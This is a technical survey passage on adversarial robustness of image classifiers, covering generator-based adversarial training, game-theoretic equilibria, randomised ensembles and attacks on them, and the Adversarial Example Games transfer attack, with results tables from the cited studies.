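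For comparison, they also trained a classifier on a fixed set of adversarial examples made in advance against an undefended network. Its accuracy under white-box PGD was 0% on MNIST and 11.4% on CIFAR-10. An attacker that adapts during training therefore makes a large difference, as the 80 rounds on MNIST suggest.

To find out how much the generator's design matters, Wang and Yu tried one that receives only the label. Once trained, it can produce only ten perturbations, one per class. These reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 91.6% to 11.2%, compared with 6.1% for a generator that received the whole image and 1.3% for PGD. Classifiers trained against the different generators had similar robustness, with accuracy between 33% and 38% under PGD, and the one trained against the label-only generator did best. It seems unlikely that ten patterns at a time could substitute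 for the worst change to each image. The patterns change during training, however, and may expose the classifier to enough variety over the whole run, or ten steps of PGD may be too weak an attack to reveal differences between the classifiers.

*Generative Adversarial Networks for Adversarial Training*, a smaller MNIST study by Dhillon and Pavse, reports a less encouraging result. With pixel changes limited to 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, FGSM reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 85.4%, and an attack network trained against that fixed classifier reduced it to 20.4%. When attack networks and classifiers were trained together, the attack networks ended up weak, and the classifiers stayed about 97% accurate against them. But the classifiers were not especially robust, since under FGSM, the only outside attack in the study, they did better than an ordinary network but mostly worse than one trained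 on FGSM examples.

Dhillon and Pavse were surprised that the attackers were so weak and suspected a mismatch in size between the two networks. Neither changing the learning rates nor updating the attacker more often helped. The 97% figure shows only that each classifier had learned to handle the attacker it was trained against. A better test would freeze the classifier and train a new attack network against it, as in *Machine vs Machine*.

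### Can a generator replace PGD?

A generator that matched PGD would save a lot of computation. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) adds that repeated gradient attacks tend to lack diversity, which a generator might supply.

*Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) provides the most informative comparison. It trains the same wide CIFAR-10 network against three attack networks. The first receives only the image, and the second also receives the loss gradient at that image. The third applies the gradient-fed network twice, recomputing the gradient in between, like a learned version of two-step PGD. Perturbations were limited to 0.031 on the 0–1 scale, or about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Accuracies are in per cent.

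| Attacker in training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, image only | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | 294 |
| Network, image and gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 618 |
| Network, two gradient steps | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 805 |
| PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | 1,311 |

Training against the image-only network gave no protection, possibly because such a network has to store all its information about the classifier in its own weights, and this information goes out of date whenever the classifier changes. The other two networks receive the gradient, which indicates where the current classifier is weak. They are better described as learned versions of PGD than as alternatives to it, and they save time mainly by taking fewer gradient steps.

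The image-only result seems to conflict with the 44% that Wang and Yu reported for a generator that also received only the image. They trained their generator for five steps per classifier step, which may have kept it better matched to the current classifier, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the gap. The CIFAR-10 results in *Machine vs Machine*, where training against an attack network barely helped against FGSM, are closer to those of Jiang and colleagues.

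The gradient-fed networks' lead over PGD training is less certain than the table suggests. Jiang and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 accuracy for PGD training from earlier work instead of training that network themselves. They did train it on CIFAR-100, where training with the two-step attacker still gave higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, 29.8% against 22.1%. But all the tests predate AutoAttack, and increasing the PGD attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered the one-step version's accuracy by another three and a half points.

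They also combined an attack network with adversarial interpolation training, which alters the labels as well as the images, and report 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD. Even Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger network scores only 73.71% under AutoAttack, a different attack. It is far more likely that PGD missed many of the interpolation-trained network's errors than that this network was more robust.

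*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) also replaces PGD with a recurrent network trained alongside the classifier, and reports significantly better robustness. Neither method has displaced PGD, which Bartoldson and colleagues still used for their CIFAR-10 robustness record in 2024.

Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, ask whether a network could in principle learn the ideal attack. They model this attack as one that follows the gradient continuously and slides along the edge of the perturbation budget once it reaches it. PGD is a version of this with finite steps. For a fixed classifier with a sufficiently smooth loss, they show that the attack's end point is a piecewise smooth function of the starting image. A large enough ReLU network can approximate this function as closely as desired, except on a small set of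 images near the boundaries between the pieces.

Haldar and Song call this attack the best possible one, but the conditions they check in their proof only identify a local maximum. If an image lies just on the gentle side of a valley in the loss, the gradient leads up that side, even if the steep slope on the other side rises higher within the budget. PGD from a single starting point has the same limitation.

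The guarantee also weakens quickly as the data become more complex. The bound on the approximation error scales as the network's size to the power $-\omega/d$, where $\omega$ measures the smoothness of the attack and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. Halving the bound therefore takes a network $2^{d/\omega}$ times as large, or about a million times when $\omega = 1$ and $d = 20$. A real network may do much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

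Haldar and Song prove that, under joint training, the classifier's worst-case loss approaches the best achievable value as the amount of data grows. They assume that the game has a Nash equilibrium and that both players come very close to their optima, which gradient training does not guarantee.

The experiments cover four classification problems with two input dimensions and two small regression datasets. On two of the classification problems, the jointly trained classifier resisted every attack better than a PGD-trained one, but the attack network was weaker than PGD. On another, the attack network matched PGD, and the classifier was slightly less robust than the PGD-trained one. A learned attacker can therefore compete with PGD when there are only two inputs to change, far fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

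## Whether the game between attacker and classifier has an equilibrium

In the 80 rounds of *Machine vs Machine*, each retraining protected the classifier from the latest attack but not from the next. If both sides always play their best reply, this exchange can end only at an equilibrium. When a zero-sum game has an equilibrium, the order in which the sides commit also makes no difference. Without one, the side that moves last can have an advantage, and this is usually the attacker once a classifier is in use.

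### Two classifiers and a coin

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with points on a line. One point is at 0, its correct label is negative, and the attacker can move it by up to 1 in either direction. Classifier 1 labels everything below −½ positive, and Classifier 2 labels everything above ½ positive. Both label the point correctly if it stays at 0. The table gives the error after each move.

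| | Move to −1 | Move to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Classifier 2 | 0 | 1 |

A defender who commits to either classifier has a worst-case error of 1, while an attacker who commits to either side causes no error. A defender who always retrains against the latest attack switches between the two classifiers forever.

Now suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose the classifier after the attacker has moved the point. Each move fools only one classifier, so the error is ½. If the attacker also chooses a side by coin toss, the two strategies form a mixed equilibrium.

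The defender's coin toss helps only if the attacker can't see the result before moving. It helps much less if the attacker can keep trying. With a fresh toss each time, an attacker who tries three times succeeds at least once with probability 7/8.

In the full example, the negative point at 0 makes up half the data, and positive points at −1 and 1 make up a quarter each. The attacker can move both positive points to 0, where both classifiers label them negative. Under attack, either classifier alone is wrong on all the data, and an even mixture of the two is wrong on three quarters of it.

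But a classifier that labels everything negative is wrong on only half the data, whatever the attacker does. If the defender can use it, the game has a pure equilibrium in which the attacker moves every positive point to 0 and no classifier can have an error below ½. Flipping a coin helped the defender only because it had no good single classifier to choose.

### When attacks have a cost

In that pure equilibrium, the attacker moves positive points that the classifier gets wrong anyway. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, consider such pointless moves unrealistic and make the attacker pay for them:

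$$\inf_h \sup_\phi \; \big[R(h, \phi) - \lambda\,\Omega(\phi)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $\phi$ is the attacker's rule for moving each input, and $R$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. Inf and sup are the lowest and highest values that the players can approach, even if they never reach them. The penalty $\Omega$ is either the share of inputs the attacker moves or the average distance of the moves, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is its weight.

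Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no pure equilibrium. They assume two labels, a classifier that picks the label from the sign of a continuous function, and data in which either label can occur at any input, however rarely.

For example, suppose the negative and positive inputs follow bell curves of equal height and width, centred on −2 and 2, with the decision boundary at 0. The attacker can move each input by up to 1 without penalty, so it shifts every negative input right by 1 and every positive input left by 1. The curves now centre on −1 and 1 but still cross at 0, so the classifier can't improve by moving the boundary. The attacker can't do better either, since every input that could be pushed across the boundary has crossed it, and the game therefore has a pure equilibrium.

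If the attacker is penalized for moving inputs, it moves only those that are correctly classified and close enough to the boundary to cross it. All positive inputs between 0 and 1 cross to the left, and none arrive from further right to replace them. The strip between 0 and 1 then contains only negative inputs. The defender gains by labelling it negative, so the old boundary is no longer the best reply to the attack. Pinot and colleagues show that this happens to any classifier, under either kind of penalty.

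The theorem holds for any positive $\lambda$, but the order of moves may matter very little. In the bell-curve example, let $v$ be the equilibrium error rate when there is no penalty for moving inputs. A defender who keeps the boundary at 0 loses at most $v$. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the share of inputs moved, an attacker who shifts every input gets at least $v - \lambda$. The minimax and maximin values therefore differ by at most $\lambda$, even though no pure equilibrium exists.

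Pinot and colleagues also conclude that the two values always differ, so an attack designed to work on every classifier is never as good as one designed for a particular classifier. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because the values can be equal without an equilibrium if a player can approach the best result but never reach it. A game without a pure equilibrium can still have a best fixed classifier. The four-entry table of classifiers and attacks in the background section had no pure equilibrium, but Classifier 2 was the best fixed choice.

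Their second theorem shows that for any fixed classifier $h_1$, some mixture does better. The defender uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise uses $h_2$, the best reply to the best attack on $h_1$. Suppose the attacker's penalty is the share of inputs moved, and $\alpha$ is larger than both $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. The worst-case risk, minus the attacker's penalty, is then strictly lower for the mixture than for $h_1$.

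This works because the condition on $\alpha$ makes the attacker's gain from fooling only $h_2$, which is $1 - \alpha$, smaller than the penalty $\lambda$, so the attacker doesn't try. Fooling $h_1$ is still worthwhile, but it now succeeds only with probability $\alpha$. The guarantee therefore depends on the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.05$, $h_1$ needs a probability above 95%, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the mixture becomes $h_1$ alone. Standard tests of robust accuracy don't penalize moves within the budget, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain in those tests.

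### An equilibrium in mixed strategies

Meunier and colleagues remove the cost and let both sides randomise. The defender chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over classifiers. The attacker can scatter each input at random over the points within its budget, which turns the original data distribution into a new one, $Q$. They prove that

$$\inf_\mu \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu,\,(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] = \max_Q \inf_\mu \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu,\,(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

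The difference between the two sides is the duality gap, so the gap is zero by the theorem. The average loss is linear in $\mu$ and in $Q$, as in von Neumann's finite games. There are infinitely many classifiers and attacks here, so the proof uses a later minimax theorem by Ky Fan, which requires one player's set of strategies to be convex and compact (roughly, closed and bounded). The attacker's set qualifies because the attacker can't move any input further than the budget.

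The loss must be non-negative and bounded. It must also be upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning the loss at a point is never lower than the limit of the losses at nearby points. For two labels, counting errors meets these conditions if the classifier's score is continuous and a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

Under these assumptions, the attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may only be able to get arbitrarily close to one, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria. An exact equilibrium exists if there are finitely many classifiers, or if the weights come from a compact set and the loss does not jump up when the weights reach a limit. A related theorem underlies Adversarial Example Games, a framework for attacking a whole class of classifiers at once.

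This result is compatible with the one from Pinot and colleagues, in whose game the players could not randomise and the attacker was penalised for each move. Randomising doesn't help the attacker against a defender who has committed to a mixture, because for each input there is a single move at least as good as any random choice of moves. It helps an attacker who has to commit first, as flipping a coin did in the small game.

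The theorem also doesn't imply that the defender needs to randomise. At the equilibrium of the earlier game with loss $(u - v)^2$, the attacker chooses 0 or 1 by coin toss, but the defender always plays ½. Meunier and colleagues prove that a fixed classifier is enough to close the gap whenever the loss is convex in the weights and the set of weights is convex, a condition neural networks do not meet. An optimal fixed classifier also exists when the classes are far enough apart, but Meunier and colleagues leave open exactly when randomising is necessary.

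*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies a related problem, in which people spend money or effort altering their own data to get a favourable decision. It looks for sufficient conditions for a random choice of classifier to beat the best fixed one. One condition is that the best fixed classifier still makes errors when people alter their data. Intuitively, randomising helps because some people can't fool two classifiers at once. If the decision-maker picks a classifier at random for each decision, these people either target some of the classifiers and risk failing, or give up because the change isn't worth the money or effort. Similarly, randomising over image classifiers doesn't help on an input if one small change fools all of them.

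### Learning a mixture

For a finite set of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues give an algorithm that learns how often to use each one. In each round, it finds the best attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss under that attack, and shifts probability away from those with higher losses. In the small game, suppose the defender starts with probabilities of 70% and 30% and takes steps of 0.1. The attacker fools the first classifier, and the probabilities become 65% and 35%. Three more rounds bring them to 50% each.

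If the algorithm finds the best attack each time, its best round out of $T$ is within $2M\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum, where $L$ is the number of classifiers and $M$ the largest possible loss. This bound is loose. In the small game, it takes 80,000 rounds to guarantee a result within 0.01 of the optimum. The larger obstacle is that finding the best attack is usually NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A second version uses an average over randomly sampled attacks that favours the most damaging ones. This makes the problem smooth and easier to solve, but only approximates the worst case.

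They tested both versions on artificial two-dimensional data, with ten randomly generated linear classifiers. The centres of the positive clusters were 3 units from the centre of the negative one. Once the attacker's budget exceeded 2, the best mixture made fewer errors under attack than the best single classifier.

Image classifiers have too many possible weight settings to list, so Meunier and colleagues used a heuristic that trains several networks on PGD examples made against the whole mixture and occasionally adjusts the probability of choosing each network. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks were over one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues kept the better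 of two runs for each setting and caution that the experiments required too much computation for them to draw precise conclusions.

Pinot and colleagues had proposed a method that needs less computation, boosted adversarial training (BAT). It trains one network against PGD, makes adversarial examples against that network, and trains a second network on them with standard training. The mixture of the two uses the first network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, it classified 55% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 26% to 40%.

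*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents fully randomised adversarial training (FRAT), which updates the networks' weights together with the probability assigned to each network. Its attacker is a version of PGD that adds random noise at each step. The paper proves that an idealised version of FRAT, with a continuous distribution over classifiers and infinitely small steps, approaches a mixed equilibrium with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/T$, where $T$ is the training time. The proof requires a smooth and bounded loss, a bounded weight space without edges, and an initial distribution that covers that whole space.

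The proof has little relevance to ordinary training, because the bound contains a term proportional to $\gamma T$, where $\gamma$ is the speed at which each classifier's weights follow their gradient. To get the $1/T$ rate, $\gamma$ has to shrink as $1/T^2$, so the weights hardly move. Convergence then comes almost entirely from shifting probability among the initial classifiers. In practice, however, FRAT starts with two to four networks and relies on gradient steps to make them robust.

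### Attacks on mixtures

All these methods need an attack on a mixture, both for training and for testing. The usual attack runs PGD on the average loss of the members. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, show that this attack can miss adversarial examples that are easy to find. For linear classifiers, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of their weight vectors, so PGD in effect attacks an averaged classifier that the defender may never use.

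Suppose a mixture uses two classifiers equally often, and both give a positive input a score of 0.9. Moving the input by 1 along the first axis lowers the first score by 1, and moving it by 1 along the second axis lowers the second score by 1. The total length of the change may not exceed 1. A move of length 1 along either axis fools one classifier, for an error of ½, and gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.54. A diagonal move of the same length lowers both scores to 0.19 and fools neither classifier, but its average loss is higher, at 0.60. PGD on the average loss therefore converges to the diagonal move and finds no errors. Restarting it from other points doesn't help, because the diagonal move has the highest average loss.

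Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each, it finds the smallest change to the input that crosses its decision boundary, combines this with the change made so far, and keeps the result only if the mixture's accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that for linear classifiers with two labels, ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists and all the classifiers are right on the original input, though it may not find the most damaging one. For neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure with a linear approximation at each step, and the guarantee no longer applies.

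The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for mixtures trained with BAT. The budget is 8 on the 0–255 scale, or 4 for ImageNet.

| Data and network | Single network, PGD | Mixture, PGD on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
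| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under ARC, every mixture is less robust than the single adversarially trained network it contains. The single networks were tested with a different attack, but Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the mixing probabilities under ARC and found that using the first network alone was always best.

The second network seems to contribute almost nothing under attack. These mixtures used the first network about 90% of the time. If ARC always fooled the second network, the ResNet-20 mixture would score about 0.9 × 45.66 = 41.1%, close to the measured 40.71%. It is plausible that the second network is this weak, because it was trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples, a method that gave little protection in Wang and Yu's experiments.

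A mixture isn't guaranteed to be robust even if attacks transfer poorly between its networks, either. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested an even mixture of three networks trained with DVERGE to have different weaknesses. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the others, but almost none when the attack targeted it. An attack that fooled only its target would leave the mixture with about 58% accuracy. Under ARC, accuracy was 14.88%, so a single change to an image could usually fool more than one network.

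These results are consistent with the theorem of Meunier and colleagues. The best mixture of a set of networks can't do worse than the best single network in the set, because the defender can always use that network every time. The BAT mixtures did worse because their designers chose the probabilities using an attack that overestimated the second network's robustness. Pinot and colleagues had expected their second theorem to guarantee that BAT would do at least as well as its first network, but that theorem assumes an attacker subject to penalties and a defender who finds exact best replies.

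Xie and colleagues compared the three training methods on CIFAR-10 by attacking the trained models with two forms of APGD adapted to mixtures. One maximises cross-entropy and the other a scaled difference between scores. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Networks | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | Score-difference attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 80.6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
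| BAT | 2 | 80.6 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 79.2 | 50.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| FRAT | 4 | 81.6 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 49.4 |

BAT looks best under the cross-entropy attack, the kind used in its training, and worst under the other attack. Meunier and colleagues' method does no better than ordinary adversarial training here, although it gained up to one point on CIFAR-100. FRAT gains 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100.

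With four networks, each FRAT training step on CIFAR-10 takes more than four times as long as an ordinary one. Prediction takes no more compute than with a single network, because the defender runs only one network per input, which is why Dbouk and Shanbhag still consider randomised mixtures worth pursuing. But the main comparison by Xie and colleagues does not include ARC. ARC lowered the measured accuracy of the BAT mixtures by 14 to 20 points on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and a much smaller drop would erase FRAT's lead.

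## Adversarial Example Games: an attack meant for a whole class of classifiers

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query a classifier has to commit to an attack first and hope that it works on whatever classifier the defender uses. Such attackers usually target a fixed substitute model and rely on the attack transferring to the real one. In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) instead train a generator against a substitute classifier that keeps learning, so that the finished attack should work on every classifier of the same type.

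### The game

Bose and colleagues call the setting NoBox, short for non-interactive black box. The attacker cannot query the target, but knows a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ that contains it, has data similar to its training data, and can train a classifier from $\mathcal{F}$. The class may be as broad as all DenseNets, a family of image classifiers. If the class contains only the target, the attack is white-box. Ordinary transfer attacks also use no queries, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of them.

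The generator $g$ receives an image $x$, its correct label $y$ and random numbers $z$, and returns an altered image within the perturbation budget. The stand-in classifier $f$ tries to label the altered images correctly:

$$\max_{g} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),\, y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. Bose and colleagues stress that this is not a GAN. The stand-in does ordinary classification on attacked data, whereas a GAN's discriminator separates real data from generated data. The loss does not reward the generator for realism, so only the budget keeps the images close to the originals.

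The game is closer to the one in *Machine vs Machine*, where an attack network and a classifier also share a single loss. Hamm and Mehra look for the minimax solution because they mainly want a robust classifier, whereas Bose and colleagues want the generator and discard the classifier, so they look for the maximin solution.

The maximin order gives the attacker a guarantee. Let $V$ be the value of the game and $g^*$ a generator that achieves it. By the definition of maximin, every classifier in $\mathcal{F}$, including the target, has an average loss of at least $V$ on the images from $g^*$. The guarantee is weak if $V$ is small, and it requires the attacker to have found $g^*$. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still lists the lack of any guarantee of success as an important disadvantage of transfer attacks.

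A stand-in that learns only from attacked images may end up unlike the target, which has usually trained on ordinary images and classifies them well. Bose and colleagues therefore add the stand-in's loss on the clean reference data:

$$\max_{g} \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),\, y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ell(f(x),\, y)\big]$$

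*Adversarial Example Games* reports that a non-zero $\lambda$ is essential for the most effective attacks. The guarantee also changes. A target's loss under attack is now at least $V_\lambda$, the value of the new game, minus $\lambda$ times the target's loss on clean data. With $V_\lambda = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, a target with a clean loss of 0.3 has a loss of at least 1.2 under attack. The bound is weaker for a target that does badly on clean images, but an attacker has less reason to attack such a target.

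### When the order of moves makes no difference

Proposition 1 of the paper gives conditions under which the minimax and maximin values are equal. The loss must be convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is. The model class must be convex, meaning that if it contains two classifiers, it also contains the classifier that averages their outputs. The generator must be able to carry out any attack within the budget, and the distance that defines the budget must be convex.

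The proof replaces the generator with the distribution of attacked data it produces. The average loss is linear in this distribution and convex in the classifier. The possible distributions form a convex set because the generator can use its random input to choose between two attacks. The set is also compact, so Ky Fan's minimax theorem applies, as it did in the proof by Meunier and colleagues.

Bose and colleagues conclude that the game has a Nash equilibrium. Strictly, this also requires that a best classifier exists. If a linear classifier can separate the attacked data perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the cross-entropy loss, so the players can approach an equilibrium but never reach one.

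The result does not contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, whose game has no pure equilibrium. Their game uses a non-convex loss (the number of errors), penalises the attacker for moving inputs and lets neither player randomise. In Proposition 1, the classifier is deterministic but the attacker may randomise, so the equilibrium need not be pure.

The example with two classifiers and a coin shows why the defender no longer needs to randomise. Classifier 1 has the score $-x - ½$ and Classifier 2 the score $x - ½$, where a positive score means a positive label. A negative point starts at 0, and the attacker can move it to −1 or 1. Either move gives one classifier a cross-entropy loss of 0.97 and the other 0.20, so a defender who tosses a coin to choose between them has an average loss of 0.59. A convex model class must also contain the average of the two scores, which is −½ everywhere.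 This average classifier labels every point negative and has a loss of 0.47 wherever the attacker moves the point. Because the loss is convex, averaging the outputs is never worse than choosing between them at random.

The set of all functions and the set of linear classifiers on fixed features both meet the convexity condition. For the set of all functions, the proof skips a step, because Fan's theorem also requires a form of continuity that classifiers with sudden jumps can violate. For two labels, the later paper *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) proves a minimax theorem for training losses, and *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) derives the same equality for the error rate.

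Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two ReLU networks generally takes a wider network, as *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020) explains. Bose and colleagues call the set of networks "almost convex" and hope that networks can approximate the equilibrium, but do not prove that they can. Meunier and colleagues point out that earlier work had shown no convex loss to be a good substitute for the error rate under attack, so even an exact solution of this game need not produce the most errors.

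### The best attack on linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with two labels, $y = \pm 1$, Proposition 2 gives the solution explicitly. The loss on an input is $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x})$, which falls as the margin $y\,w^\top x$ grows. If the attacker can change each input value by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest possible reduction in the margin is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert w \rVert_1$. The defender therefore has to solve

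$$w^* \in \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1 + e^{-y\,w^\top x \,+\, \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1}\big)\big]$$

and the attacker's best reply to $w^*$ is

$$g^*(x, y) = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w^*)$$

This attack is FGSM applied to the optimal defender. It shifts all positive examples in one direction and all negative examples in the opposite direction, each by the same amount, which brings the averages of the two classes closer together. The generator needs no random input.

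Bose and colleagues describe the defender's problem as L1-regularised logistic regression. The L1 penalty is usually added to the average loss, but here it sits inside the exponent, so it has little effect on examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin.

For an equilibrium, $w^*$ must also be the best reply to $g^*$. With the attack fixed, the margin is $y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\,w^\top \operatorname{sign}(w^*)$. If no weight in $w^*$ is zero, small changes to the weights do not change their signs, so near $w^*$ this margin equals $y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$. The losses for these two margins therefore have the same gradient at $w^*$, namely zero. Because the loss is convex, no other weights do better against the fixed attack.

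The condition on zero weights matters because the cycle that Balcan and colleagues described ends only if the attacker moves an input to exactly zero and the defender ignores that input. The formula for $g^*$ does not produce that move, because it depends on the sign of a weight that is zero.

The guarantee covers a classifier's loss, not its error rate, as an example with one input shows. Suppose the input is always 1 or −1 and its sign matches the label 80% of the time. Without an attack, the best weight is 1.39 and the loss is 0.50. With a budget of 0.25, the attacker lowers every positive example by 0.25 and raises every negative one by 0.25. The best weight drops to 0.99 and the loss rises to 0.61, which is the lowest loss any classifier of this kind can have on the attacked data. The attack makes the best classifier less confident but causes no new mistakes, and the lowest possible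 error rate is still 20%.

### F-entropy

The $\mathcal{F}$-entropy of a labelled dataset is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that any classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ can achieve on it. A high value means that no classifier in $\mathcal{F}$ can label the data well. The attacker therefore tries to produce the attacked dataset with the highest $\mathcal{F}$-entropy. With the extra term for clean data, the attacker instead maximizes the $\mathcal{F}$-entropy of a mixture of attacked and clean examples, in equal parts when $\lambda = 1$.

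In the original GAN, when the discriminator is optimal, the generator's objective reduces to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data. Similarly, when the stand-in classifier is optimal here, the generator's objective becomes a measure of how hard a single dataset is to classify.

Proposition 3 states that enlarging the model class never raises the $\mathcal{F}$-entropy, since the larger class contains all the old classifiers and perhaps a better one. The lower limit is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the classifier can be any function.

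In the one-input example, the attacked positive examples lie at 0.75 and −1.25, and the negative ones at −0.75 and 1.25. No two examples with different labels share a position, so a classifier that can be any function could learn to label them all correctly and bring its loss to zero, compared with 0.50 on the original data. The best attack on linear classifiers would thus help a more flexible classifier, because the generator is given the correct label and the direction of the shift reveals it. No attack on the flexible classifier does better than leaving the data unchanged.

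Bose and colleagues illustrate the same dependence with two interlocking crescents of points. The best attack against linear classifiers shifts each crescent as a whole. When the classifiers use polynomial features, the best attack pushes the tips of the crescents together, and the $\mathcal{F}$-entropy is lower than in the linear case.

An attacker who is unsure about the target might therefore choose a broad class, since an attack that works on all of $\mathcal{F}$ also works on any part of it. But a broader class lowers the guaranteed loss $V$. A single robust classifier in the class is enough to limit $V$, which can't exceed that classifier's worst-case loss.

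### From the theorem to neural networks

For images, the generator encodes the picture and uses the encoding to choose one of $K$ categories at random, where $K$ is the number of classes. Bose and colleagues suggest that the category may act as a target label for the attack. A decoder then turns the encoding, the category and the correct label into a perturbation.

The output layer produces a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, subtracts the original pixel value and multiplies the difference by $\varepsilon$. This keeps the altered image within the valid range, but a mid-grey pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon/2$, half the permitted amount. The generator therefore can't produce every permitted attack, contrary to the assumption in Proposition 1.

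In the maximin problem, the classifier responds to the generator, so an exact method would train the stand-in classifier to its optimum before each generator step. Bose and colleagues instead let the generator take up to 20 steps on the same batch, stopping early if it fools the stand-in, before they update the stand-in. The order does not affect the value of the idealised game, but it might with neural networks, and the training procedure has no convergence guarantee.

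"Adversarial Example Games" also reports that the attack worked best when the stand-in classifier was itself adversarially trained, for example on PGD examples. The paper suggests that a robust stand-in gives the generator a more useful training signal.

### Attacks on unseen classifiers

The experiments used MNIST with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale and CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8 on the 0–255 scale. Bose and colleagues compared Adversarial Example Games (AEG) with four variants of iterated FGSM designed for transfer:

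- MI-Attack adds momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step.
- DI-Attack also resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient.
- TID-Attack additionally smooths the gradient.
- SGM-Attack relies more on gradients that pass through a network's skip connections, so it works only on networks that have them.

In the first test, the attacker knew the target's architecture but not its training data. Bose and colleagues split each dataset into parts of 10,000 examples, trained a classifier on each part, and used one classifier to attack the others. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, AEG succeeded 87.0% of the time, compared with 84.0% for DI-Attack, the best competitor. On MNIST the two tied at 89.5%. TID-Attack succeeded only 9.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, probably because its smoothing suits larger photographs.

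When the attacker also had the full training data, AEG no longer led on CIFAR-10, where it reached 98.5% while MI-Attack and DI-Attack both reached 99.9%. It still led on MNIST. Training a stand-in classifier alongside the generator may be most useful when the attacker is uncertain about the target, as the theory would suggest.

In the second test, the attacker knew the training data but not the architecture. The table gives some of the error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

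| Source network | Target network | No attack | DI-Attack | AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | 11.2 | 77.4 | 93.8 |
| ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet | 6.8 | 74.0 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Inception-v3 | 9.9 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 11.2 | 61.1 | 93.7 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 13.1 | 64.5 | 96.1 |

AEG did best in every comparison that used these three source networks, often by a wide margin. The theorem can't explain this, because the targets had different architectures and so were outside the stand-in's class. The networks may share enough weaknesses for the attack to transfer.

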